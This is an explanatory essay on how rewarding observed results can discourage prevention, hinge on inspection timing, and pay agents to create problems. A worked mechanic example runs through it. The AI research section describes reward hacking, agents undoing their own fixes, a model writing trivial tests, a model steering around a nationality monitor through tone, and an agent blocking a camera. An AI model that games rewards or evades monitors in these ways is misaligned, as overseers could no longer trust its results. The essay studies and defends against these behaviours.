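# Prevented problems, evaluation windows and incentives to create problems in order to fix them

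## Three ways that judging by observed results goes wrong

People often judge whoever looks after a machine, a hospital ward or a computer network by whether the visible problems went away. A garage that charges per repair earns its money on this basis. Voters who reward a government for ending a crisis apply much the same test, and so do developers who train an artificial intelligence (AI) system by scoring its finished answers. This approach is attractive because the result is usually what people wanted, and checking it takes less expertise than checking the work behind it. But it goes wrong in three ways, which disaster planners, economists and AI researchers have described under different names. Nobody gets credit for a problem that never arose. Whether a fix appears to have worked depends on when somebody checks it. And anyone who earns money per solved problem may gain by causing problems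 to solve.

Outcome feedback means any reward, payment or judgment that depends only on observed results. The most important result here is a resolution, an observed change from "problem present" to "problem absent". In process supervision, the judge instead looks at the actions or reasoning steps themselves. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two at the AI company DeepMind by training language models on grade-school arithmetic problems. In one comparison, the two kinds of training left nearly the same share of wrong final answers, 23.5 and 22.3 percent. But among problems with a correct final answer, the best model that learned by reinforcement directly from final answers made reasoning mistakes in 12.4 percent of cases, against 3.8 percent for the best process-based method. Checking only the final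 answers could not have revealed those mistakes.

Rewards and penalties based on results can depend on events or on states. An event-based reward is given each time someone resolves a problem, like a fee per repair or a bounty per dead pest. A state-based reward or penalty depends on how long the problem lasts and how severe it is, like a contract that deducts money for every hour a machine stands idle.

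### A mechanic who earns money per repair

Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.25 in any month, and the owner pays a mechanic 4 for each repair. A repair costs the mechanic 1 in parts and time, leaving a profit of 3. The mechanic could also service the machine every month, which would cut the chance of a breakdown to 0.05, but this costs the mechanic 1 a month and the owner doesn't pay for it. Or the mechanic could cause a breakdown, for example by loosening a bolt, at a cost of 0.5. Each breakdown costs the owner 10 in lost output. Assume that the machine breaks at most once a month and that every repair works.

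A mechanic who only repairs can expect three breakdowns a year and earn 12 × 0.25 × 3 = 9. Servicing loses money, bringing in 12 × (0.05 × 3 − 1) = −10.2. If the mechanic causes a breakdown in every month that would otherwise have none, a quarter of the months yield the full profit of 3 and the rest yield 2.5, for a yearly total of 12 × (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 2.5) = 31.5.

| Mechanic's policy | Expected breakdowns a year | Mechanic's expected yearly gain | Owner's yearly breakdown losses |
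|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Service monthly, repair when needed | 0.6 | −10.2 | 6 |
| Cause a breakdown in every month without one | 12 | 31.5 | 120 |

Of the three policies, the one that is best for the owner pays the mechanic the least, and the one that is worst for the owner pays the most. This remains true when the repair fees are added to the owner's losses (the totals become 42, 8.4 and 168). Servicing costs 12 a year and saves 24 in lost output alone, so both the owner and the mechanic could gain from it if the contract let them share the surplus.

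Servicing leaves the mechanic 1.6 a month worse off than waiting. The work costs 1, and the other 0.6 is lost business, since servicing prevents a fifth of a breakdown per month and each breakdown is worth 3 to the mechanic. Even if servicing cost the mechanic nothing, it would earn him 1.8 a year, against 9 for waiting. If the owner doubles the repair fee to 8, hoping for more effort, the problem gets worse. The gap between waiting and servicing grows from 19.2 a year to 28.8, and causing breakdowns now brings in 79.5.

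A prevented problem is one that would have occurred if someone had not acted. In a hundred months with servicing, the machine breaks down in about five and runs without a breakdown in ninety-five. If servicing never causes damage, about seventy-five of those ninety-five months would have passed without a breakdown anyway, and the mechanic prevented one in each of the other twenty. All ninety-five look the same in the owner's records. No "problem present" entry appears for the twenty, so there is no resolution to pay for. To credit the mechanic for them, the owner would need a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the servicing, which a list of completed repairs does not provide.

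### The same pay as a training signal

A computer program in training can end up behaving like the mechanic without doing the mechanic's calculation. One way to train such a program is reinforcement learning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats as a framework for making decisions in sequence, under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. The program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action or at the end of a run. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to make choices that came before high reward more likely. The designer's intentions affect this adjustment only so far as the designer managed to put them into the reward.

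Most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks uses outcome rewards alone, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). *VeriGate* (2026) describes such a reward as a single number for the entire run, which typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct. According to the same paper, this kind of reward is reliable and hard to cheat when the checker is trustworthy, but it gives no direct information about which steps helped.

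Suppose a learning agent replaces the mechanic and its reward is the mechanic's profit. Waiting and repairing earns an average of 0.75 a month, servicing −0.85, and causing breakdowns 2.625. When the agent tries servicing, its reward falls, and training makes it less likely to service again. If it once knocks a bolt loose by accident and then gets paid for the repair, training makes it slightly more likely to knock bolts loose. This can happen without greed or a plan. But the agent must be able to take the harmful action, and it must arrive at that action, by accident or by reasoning, often enough for the reward to reinforce it. The averages alone don't show how often that happens.

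### The repair that fails the day after inspection

So far every repair has held. Now suppose the owner inspects the machine seven days after each job and pays the 4 only if it is running. Those seven days are the evaluation window, the period after an action in which results count towards judging it. A mechanic can replace a cracked part for 1 and make 3, or glue it for 0.5, still pass the inspection and make 3.5. The glue fails on the eighth day, so the owner loses another 10 and calls the mechanic back for a new paid job.

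Such a glue patch is a temporary repair, one that holds until someone has checked that it worked and then fails. If the owner inspected after thirty days, the patch would lose the mechanic 0.5, while the sound repair would still make 3 unless an unrelated fault had stopped the machine by then. The later inspection would reverse the ranking of the two methods, even though the work is the same.

This matters even if the mechanic honestly believes the glue will hold. An owner who compares two mechanics on day seven sees two perfect records and gives the next contract to the cheaper one, who used glue, so the owner favors glue without anyone intending it. An early check can also reject a good repair. A new bearing that runs badly for ten days before it settles would fail the inspection on day seven, and the mechanic who fitted it would earn nothing for a repair that might last for years.

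### Telling the effects apart

All of these failures can occur under one contract, but changing its terms one at a time shows that they are separate faults that need different remedies.

Cutting the repair fee from 4 to 1.25 makes sabotage unprofitable, because a repair then earns a profit of only 0.25 and causing a breakdown costs 0.5. Servicing still loses money, because nobody credits the mechanic for months without a breakdown. Keeping the fee at 4 and paying the mechanic 1.6 for each monthly service raises the earnings from servicing to 9 a year, the same as waiting for breakdowns, so the missing credit no longer deters servicing. But causing breakdowns still earns 31.5, and a mechanic who collected the servicing money and then loosened the bolt would earn 37.5. Lengthening the evaluation window to a year stops the mechanic from using glue but not from loosening the bolt, because a breakdown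 that the mechanic causes and then repairs properly will pass an inspection at any date.

The first and third effects can overlap. A manufactured problem is one that an agent causes, or lets happen, to earn the reward for resolving it. This includes a breakdown that follows when a mechanic hears a bearing grinding and says nothing, because a breakdown is worth 3. To an observer, this mechanic looks the same as a colleague who never listens to the bearings because nobody pays for listening. Splitting the 1.6 a month into its two parts helps somewhat to distinguish the effects. The 1 is work without credit, and a mechanic who had to pay for servicing out of a fixed wage would face it too. The 0.6 is a positive interest in breakdowns, which a fixed wage would remove.

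Hiding a problem or disabling whatever detects it is different from the failures described above. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) classes both hiding problems and creating them as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for not seeing any messes, it may close its eyes or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. If it is rewarded for cleaning up messes, it may make more of them. The paper also describes an agent that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor that counts the score.

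The robot with its eyes shut has produced a false record, because the office is dirty and its camera shows nothing. The robot that spills coffee and mops it up has produced a true one, since there was a mess and it is gone. The mechanic's record is also true: the machine broke, the repair worked, the glued part was holding on day seven, and nothing went wrong in the month after the service. A mechanic who disconnected the fault light, or who billed for repairing a machine that had never stopped, would have produced a false record, like the first robot. A better sensor or an honest witness would catch either of those, but would only confirm what the owner already believes about the glue and the bolt.

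Creating problems and concealing them are profitable under different contracts. A mechanic who is paid per repair has no reason to conceal a breakdown, because a breakdown that nobody notices earns nothing. Concealment becomes attractive when pay depends on the absence of problems. This is one reason why switching from event-based to state-based pay can reduce the incentive to create problems but add an incentive to hide them.

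The mechanic who merely skips the servicing does only what the owner pays for. That isn't gaming the contract, so it shouldn't be called reward hacking either.

### Where the names come from

The lack of credit for preventing a problem is often called the "preparedness paradox". Juliette Kayyem, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, said in NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022) that the better people prepare, the less destruction follows, and then everyone wonders why they prepared. Her example is the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers would misread the date when the year rolled over to 00. Programmers corrected the software in advance, little happened on 1 January, and many people now remember the effort as an overreaction. Kayyem argues that little happened because the effort worked. The phrase had a different meaning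 in 1949, when General Bradley used it before a congressional subcommittee to describe how military readiness could bankrupt the country it was supposed to protect.

The economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in *Der Kobra-Effekt* (Siebert 2002, first published in 2001), a book on mistakes in economic policy. He took the title from a story about British rule in India. In the story, the government in Delhi offers a bounty for every dead cobra, and people start to breed cobras for the money. When the government cancels the bounty, the breeders release their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The story is historically doubtful, but writers now use the term for many kinds of perverse incentives as well as for manufactured problems in the strict sense. The idea is much older than the term, since Mark Twain remarks in his autobiography that the best way to increase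 the wolves in America or the snakes in India is to pay for their scalps.

There is no popular name for the way a judgement can depend on when the results are checked. The closest is "fixes that fail", a standard pattern in system dynamics, the study of how feedback loops drive the behaviour of organisations and other systems. In this pattern, a remedy works at first but then causes side effects that bring the problem back or make it worse. A temporary repair can fail this way, but it can also just wear out, as the glue did.

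The "prevention paradox", described by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, is that a measure which brings large benefits to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Rose (2001), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, a reprint of a 1985 paper, illustrates the arithmetic with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 have the lowest individual risk, 0.7 per thousand births, but there are so many of them that they have about half of all affected babies, while mothers of 40 and over have only 13 percent. The paradox is separate from the problems in this section because it concerns how risk and benefit are spread over many people, and would hold even if everyone could see exactly which cases a measure had prevented.

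During the COVID-19 pandemic, some commentators called the preparedness paradox the "prevention paradox", which is Rose's term for a different idea. In a 2020 interview carried by the news site CodeBlue, the German virologist Christian Drosten used the term for people who saw that the hospitals were not overwhelmed and could not understand why their shops had to shut. The health-policy article *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking* likewise attached Rose's name to the complaint that the benefits of prevention stay hidden and so go undervalued. The mistake is understandable, because Rose also mentioned that effect in his paper on the prevention paradox. He wrote that doctors lose heart over preventive work partly because it brings them few grateful patients, in a field "where success is marked by a non-event".

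## The view that better measures of results are enough

The owner in the example pays for repairs but wants a machine that runs. On one view, this mismatch explains most of what goes wrong, and the solution is to keep judging by results but pay for a better result.

The usual example is a vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, which Russell and Norvig (1995) consider in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. They warn in a footnote that a clever machine could bring in a load of dirt every morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition, the machine doesn't need dirt from outside, since it can dump what it has collected on the floor and collect it again. The suggested replacement is one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. The machine then loses points for as long as dirt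 lies on the floor, and removing the dirt only stops the loss.

The later edition also draws a general rule from the example, that designers should score what they want in the environment and not how they think the agent should behave. This rule supports outcome feedback, because a designer who scores clean squares instead of prescribing a cleaning route may get a better route that nobody had thought of. Similarly, the owner of the machine doesn't need to know whether oil, new belts or a vibration sensor would prevent the most breakdowns, as long as the mechanic has a reason to find out.

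### Charging for breakdowns

Suppose the owner scraps the repair fee and charges the mechanic 10 for every breakdown, the value of the output lost while the machine stands idle. The mechanic still spends 1 on each repair, 1 on each monthly service and 0.5 on loosening a bolt. A mechanic who only repairs now loses 12 × 0.25 × 11 = 33 a year. Servicing the machine every month cuts the loss to 12 × (1 + 0.05 × 11) = 18.6, while loosening a bolt in every month that would otherwise have no breakdown raises it to 12 × (11 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 136.5.

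| Mechanic's policy | Yearly gain with a fee of 4 per repair | Yearly gain with a charge of 10 per breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 9 | −33 |
| Service monthly, repair when needed | −10.2 | −18.6 |
| Cause a breakdown in every month without one | 31.5 | −136.5 |

The mechanic's ranking of the three policies now matches the owner's. Nobody would sign a contract in which every option loses money, but adding a flat monthly payment solves that without changing the ranking. At 2 a month, a mechanic who services the machine earns 5.4 a year, and one who waits for breakdowns loses 9.

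This arrangement credits prevention without anyone having to identify a prevented breakdown. Over a hundred months, servicing reduces the number of charges from about twenty-five to about five. The owner still can't tell in which twenty months servicing prevented a breakdown, but doesn't need to, because the mechanic benefits by paying fewer charges. Each month of servicing costs 1 and saves an expected 0.2 × 11 = 2.2.

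Preventing neglect takes a larger charge than preventing sabotage. Let n be the charge per breakdown minus any repair fee that the owner still pays. In a month when the machine would have run, causing a breakdown costs the mechanic 0.5 + 1 + n, so sabotage loses money once n is above −1.5. Servicing costs 1 and saves 0.2 × (1 + n), so it pays only once n is above 4. With a charge of 2 and no repair fee, the mechanic would therefore have no reason to loosen bolts or to service the machine. At n = 10, the mechanic bears the owner's whole loss and so chooses what the owner would choose.

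The charge also discourages gluing the part. Gluing saves the mechanic 0.5, but when the glue fails on the eighth day, the mechanic owes another 10 and has to do another repair. Making the glue last past an inspection date wouldn't avoid the charge, provided the contract is still running when the damage shows. Similarly, Russell and Norvig would measure the vacuum cleaner over a whole shift or a lifetime, because scoring only the first hour of the day favors machines that start fast and then do little.

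So one change to the contract deals with all three faults, at least in this example, and the owner still looks only at results. This is the best case for the view, and I think it's strong.

### Bonuses that an agent cannot collect by going in circles

Penalties that arrive only when something breaks give a learning agent little guidance in the meantime, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. These rewards can bring back the incentive to create problems in order to fix them. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal without punishing it for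 riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short track. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, so the agent gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back. It can now gain 1 point per round trip by moving back and forth indefinitely, without ever reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step in the wrong direction, the agent loses 2 points per round trip, the same as before the bonus.

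Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any estimate of how good the state is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. (With γ = 1, nothing shrinks.) Over n steps, from s₀ to sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

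[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum, γΦ(s₁) and every other term between the first and the last appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only the first and last terms remain, so a detour that rejoins the route at the same state and time adds nothing to the sum.

Let Φ be 10 when the machine is sound and 0 when it is broken, and let γ be 0.9. If the machine stays sound for two steps, the agent receives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on each, for a total of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. If the agent breaks the machine on the first step and mends it on the second, it receives −10 and then 9. The 9 comes one step later, so it is discounted to 8.1, and the total is again −1.9. For any γ, both routes total 10γ² − 10. The bolt and the repair still reduce the agent's ordinary reward, so it ends up with less than if it had left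 the machine alone.

Shaping of this kind does not change which policy is best. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since it subtracts the same amount from every action available in a state, the best action stays best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition to the reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment.

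The repair fee fails this test because it pays 4 when the machine goes from broken to sound but takes nothing back when it goes from sound to broken. To turn the fee into a difference of potentials, with γ = 1, the owner would have to reclaim 4 at every breakdown. That would make n zero in the earlier calculation, so sabotage would lose 16.5 a year. But the mechanic would still do better by waiting for breakdowns, which would cost 3 a year, than by servicing the machine, which would cost 12.6. Potential-based shaping makes it safe to add a bonus, but it doesn't credit prevention if the underlying reward ignores breakdowns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps to explain why. It proves that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good its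 actions are. The bonus guides the agent's search without changing the underlying reward.

In practice, the hint may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed, although the results depended much less on the size of the potential-based terms than on the size of the ordinary ones.

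### What the owner forgot to charge for

A charge for each breakdown doesn't penalize other losses. A mechanic who owes 10 per breakdown could run the machine at half speed, so that it never breaks but produces half as much. The owner can charge for lost output instead, but that charge won't cover defective products or fumes.

AI designers run into the same difficulty when they reward a state of the world. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over, which raised that face without stacking the block. The designers had rewarded a state, rather than an event the arm could repeat to collect more reward, but it was the wrong state.

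In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues show how demanding a complete list would have to be. They call a stand-in reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise it while lowering the true reward. In their example, someone wants three rooms cleaned and cares equally about each. If the reward covers only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, though the second has done twice as much of what the person wanted. A reward that covers two of the three rooms is not hackable here, because cleaning one room never scores higher than cleaning two. But if the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a stand-in reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally.

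That theorem sets a very strict standard, since a reward fails it by ranking even one pair of policies wrongly, however unlikely an agent is to find them. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem doesn't show that charging for breakdowns would work badly, but it does show that moving from events to states doesn't guarantee that a reward can't be hacked.

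The owner also has to be able to measure the state. Russell and Norvig concede in the same footnote that finding out how clean a floor is takes more effort than weighing the dirt. The mechanic also now has a reason to hide breakdowns. Even with a perfect sensor, the owner would have to choose how to combine its readings. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* points out that steady, mediocre cleaning and energetic cleaning with long breaks can produce the same average cleanliness. An owner with a delivery deadline may view ten one-hour stops quite differently from one ten-hour stop.

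### Breakdowns that the mechanic did not cause

Even a mechanic who services the machine every month pays for 0.6 breakdowns a year that care would not have prevented. A flat payment can cover this cost for one machine, but with several machines, the mechanic has a reason to be choosy about which ones to service.

Suppose the owner has a second, older machine, which breaks down with probability 0.5 a month if neglected and 0.25 if serviced. Servicing it prevents three breakdowns a year, against 2.4 on the newer machine, so the mechanic's time is worth more on the older one. But before payment, the mechanic would lose 12 × (1 + 0.25 × 11) = 45 a year on the older machine and only 18.6 on the newer one. With the same flat payment of 24 for either, the mechanic would gain 5.4 on the newer machine and lose 21 on the older one, so a sensible mechanic turns the older one down. If someone does take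 it on, the owner may compare its three breakdowns a year with 0.6 on the newer machine and conclude that this mechanic is bad at the job.

The obvious correction is to pay for the difference between expected and actual breakdowns. If the owner credits 10 for each breakdown expected on a neglected machine, the credit is 30 for the new machine and 60 for the old one. Servicing then earns 11.4 on the new machine and 15 on the old, so the mechanic prefers to service the old machine, where the work does more good. Because the credit is fixed in advance, it doesn't change how servicing, waiting and sabotage rank on either machine. But the owner now needs to know the counterfactual baselines of 0.25 and 0.5, which the charge per breakdown had seemed to make unnecessary.

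### When a penalty falls on the rescue

AI researchers have tried to avoid both the incomplete list of harms and the blame for other people's problems by penalising an agent for changing its surroundings more than the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the total reward as the task reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the present state is from a baseline state and β sets the strength of the penalty. How well this works depends almost entirely on which baseline the designer chooses.

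The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. When the customer eats the sushi, the change is irreversible, and the agent is penalized for it despite not causing it. With two of the three measures of change they tried, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left it alone.

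A baseline that seems better is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start, but it can penalise prevention itself. It gives the agent no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the customer eats it in that world too. In another simulation, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. The agent can end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the 50.

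Krakovna and colleagues observed this behavior, which they call offsetting. Of eight versions of the penalty with this baseline, five led the agent to save the vase and then return it to the belt, and a sixth did so part of the time. The other two penalized only irreversible changes, so the agent incurred no penalty for lifting the vase off the belt and had no reason to put it back. Without any penalty, the agent behaved almost perfectly. If a mechanic were judged on similar terms, keeping a machine running in a month when it would otherwise have broken down would count as unwanted interference.

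Their remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing. The agent may be penalized once, when it earns its reward for lifting the vase off the belt. On the next step the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe, so leaving it there brings no penalty. With this baseline, all eight versions behaved well in the vase simulation. To catch delayed harm, such as the breaking of a vase that the agent itself put on a belt, the method also has to simulate what follows from each of the two states. The tests used tiny grid worlds in which the program could compute exactly what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the researchers offered them as a proof of concept.

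Two years later, much the same team found a case that the stepwise baseline gets wrong. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagine an agent that leaves the house to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The team therefore recommended going back to a comparison with inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

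Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish the two cases. Closing the door undoes something the agent did on the way to its goal, which a designer wants. Putting the vase back on the belt undoes what the task was meant to achieve. The inaction baseline allows both actions, and the stepwise baseline discourages both. One proposed solution is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear end point, that a large enough reward could make the agent ignore later side effects, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off. In 2021 they considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

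They also point out that doing nothing is a harmless default for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a highway would crash. An agent whose job is to keep something running is in the same position as the driver, because harm follows when the agent stops acting. If inaction is the standard, a mechanic who lets a machine fail is not held responsible for the failure.

For tasks with a definite goal, Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. The designer could use it to forbid the agent from undoing the effects of reaching the goal, while still letting it undo other effects, such as by closing a door it had opened. The designer could separate the two kinds of undoing this way only if they already knew what causes what.

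## The view that actions and causes must be judged as well

Charging for breakdowns can make the mechanic behave well, but it doesn't show the owner why the machine ran. According to a second view, no measure of results, however complete, can show this, so whoever sets the reward must also look at what the agent did and what caused the problem.

### Different histories with the same record

Let h be the complete history of a month, including the mechanic's actions, the causes of any breakdown and the luck. Let o(h) be the part that the owner records as results, such as "ran all month" or "stopped for a day, then ran again". Outcome feedback is any reward of the form R(h) = f(o(h)), where f can be any rule at all. If two histories leave the same record, so that o(h₁) = o(h₂), then

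R(h₁) = f(o(h₁)) = f(o(h₂)) = R(h₂)

That is the whole proof. A more elaborate f doesn't help, because it receives the same input both times.

Suppose the mechanic greases a bearing in January that was about to seize. In February he greases one that would have lasted for years, and in March he skips the service and nothing breaks. The owner writes "ran all month" each time, so the mechanic earns the same for preventing a breakdown, for guarding against one that wasn't coming and for being lucky. In April a worn belt snaps and the mechanic replaces it. In May he loosens a bolt, waits for the machine to stop and tightens the bolt again. The owner records both months as "stopped for a day, then ran again". To tell apart months with the same record, the owner needs to know what the mechanic did, what caused the stop or what would have happened otherwise. A camera pointed at the bolts would help,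 but the reward would then depend on more than results.

Watching for longer does not always reveal sabotage. A mechanic who breaks the machine in every quiet month is easy to detect, because it breaks down twelve times a year. But if he does it in only one quiet month out of three, the machine breaks down with probability 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5 a month, the same rate as the older machine in the earlier example when nobody services it. An owner who has only the log, and doesn't know how often this machine ought to fail, could not tell even from decades of entries whether the cause was age or sabotage.

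An evaluation that checks only the final state treats even more histories as the same. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes contrasts the goal that humans remain in control with the goal that they ultimately wind up in control. A plan that takes power away from people and returns it much later achieves the second goal but not the first. A reward based on hourly checks could distinguish the two, just as a penalty for downtime distinguishes a machine that kept running from one that stopped and restarted, but neither would show who caused the interruption.

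The proof does not show that paying for results must encourage sabotage. The charge of 10 per breakdown treats the snapped belt and the loosened bolt alike, but it still deters the mechanic from loosening bolts because he pays for every breakdown he causes. The proof matters more when the owner cannot charge the full loss, as when the factory burns down and the mechanic could not pay for it. It also matters more when someone has to judge a single case, such as whether to dismiss the mechanic after one bad breakdown.

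### Grading the steps

The most direct response is process supervision, which here means grading the mechanic on whether he inspected the belts and left the bolts tight. He then gets credit for a service when he does it, and nobody has to work out which breakdowns it prevented. Uesato and colleagues showed in their arithmetic experiment that grading steps can also remove faults that leave the final answer looking correct.

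But grading each step does not stop an agent from setting up a later reward. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually feed step grades into ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits each step with the rewards that follow it. The agent therefore learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward. If the owner graded the mechanic on neat work but still paid 4 per repair, the mechanic would have a reason to loosen the bolt and to do it neatly.

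### Approval in place of later reward

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", breaks this link. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent at step i learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected sum of γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) over all later steps j

Under MONA, it learns to maximize only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing its results. The agent can still plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee.

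The mechanic earns 4 per repair. In ordinary training, loosening a bolt costs 0.5 and leads to a repair profit of 3, so the algorithm credits the loosening with 2.5. Under MONA, the 3 counts only for the repair, so loosening the bolt loses 0.5 even if the overseer notices nothing wrong and gives it an approval of zero. Servicing costs 1, but if the overseer expects it to prevent a fifth of a breakdown on average, saving 2 in lost output, the overseer can immediately add 2 to its reward. Servicing then gains a net 1, even in a month with nothing in the log.

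This calculation requires the sabotage and the repair to fall into separate steps. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, none of them enough alone, from single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high reward by itself. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind. They advise making each step no larger than what the overseer can evaluate accurately. An owner who graded a whole month's work at once by its results would recreate the repair fee's incentive to cause damage and then fix it.

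They tested the method in three settings, giving ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards in each. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA-trained model received less measured reward but wrote better programs. This setting is the closest of the three to the mechanic's scheme, because the agent uses its first step to make its second easier. The researchers had to prompt the model to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it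 explored.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow did so in 70 percent of cases. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or more doubtful tone depending on the applicant's nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its score dropped sharply. The MONA-trained model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and swapping the labels made no difference.

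The third setting is Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined data the original team had released from a neural-network version of this setting. The rate of reward hacking was 91.5 percent under ordinary training and zero under MONA, where the agent did what the designers wanted 99.9 percent of the time. Heath confirmed these figures from the team's data but did not rerun the training, so the result has not been independently replicated by this work.

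None of these agents caused a problem and then was rewarded for solving it. The argument that MONA would prevent this relies on the incentive having the same structure as the ones these agents faced, rather than on a direct test.

The result depends heavily on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring how well it did. The hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the real result and passes it back as approval is using ordinary reinforcement learning.

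### Removing reward that flows through the problem

MONA prevents everything that happens after an action from affecting that action's reward. A more selective method blocks only the path by which sabotage increases the reward. It starts from a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows running from the agent's action to whatever it affects and on to the reward. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. For the mechanic paid per repair, one such chain runs from the loosened bolt through the breakdown to the fee.

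Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training an agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through a "delicate" part of the world. They call something delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately manipulating it. The designer draws a causal diagram, marks the delicate part, and estimates how that part would develop if the agent followed some default behavior. The agent then receives the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed that way, whatever its action actually did to that part.

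In their example, an agent is sent to fetch ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so. Under the path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But the agent still responds to the actual state of the world. When the researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

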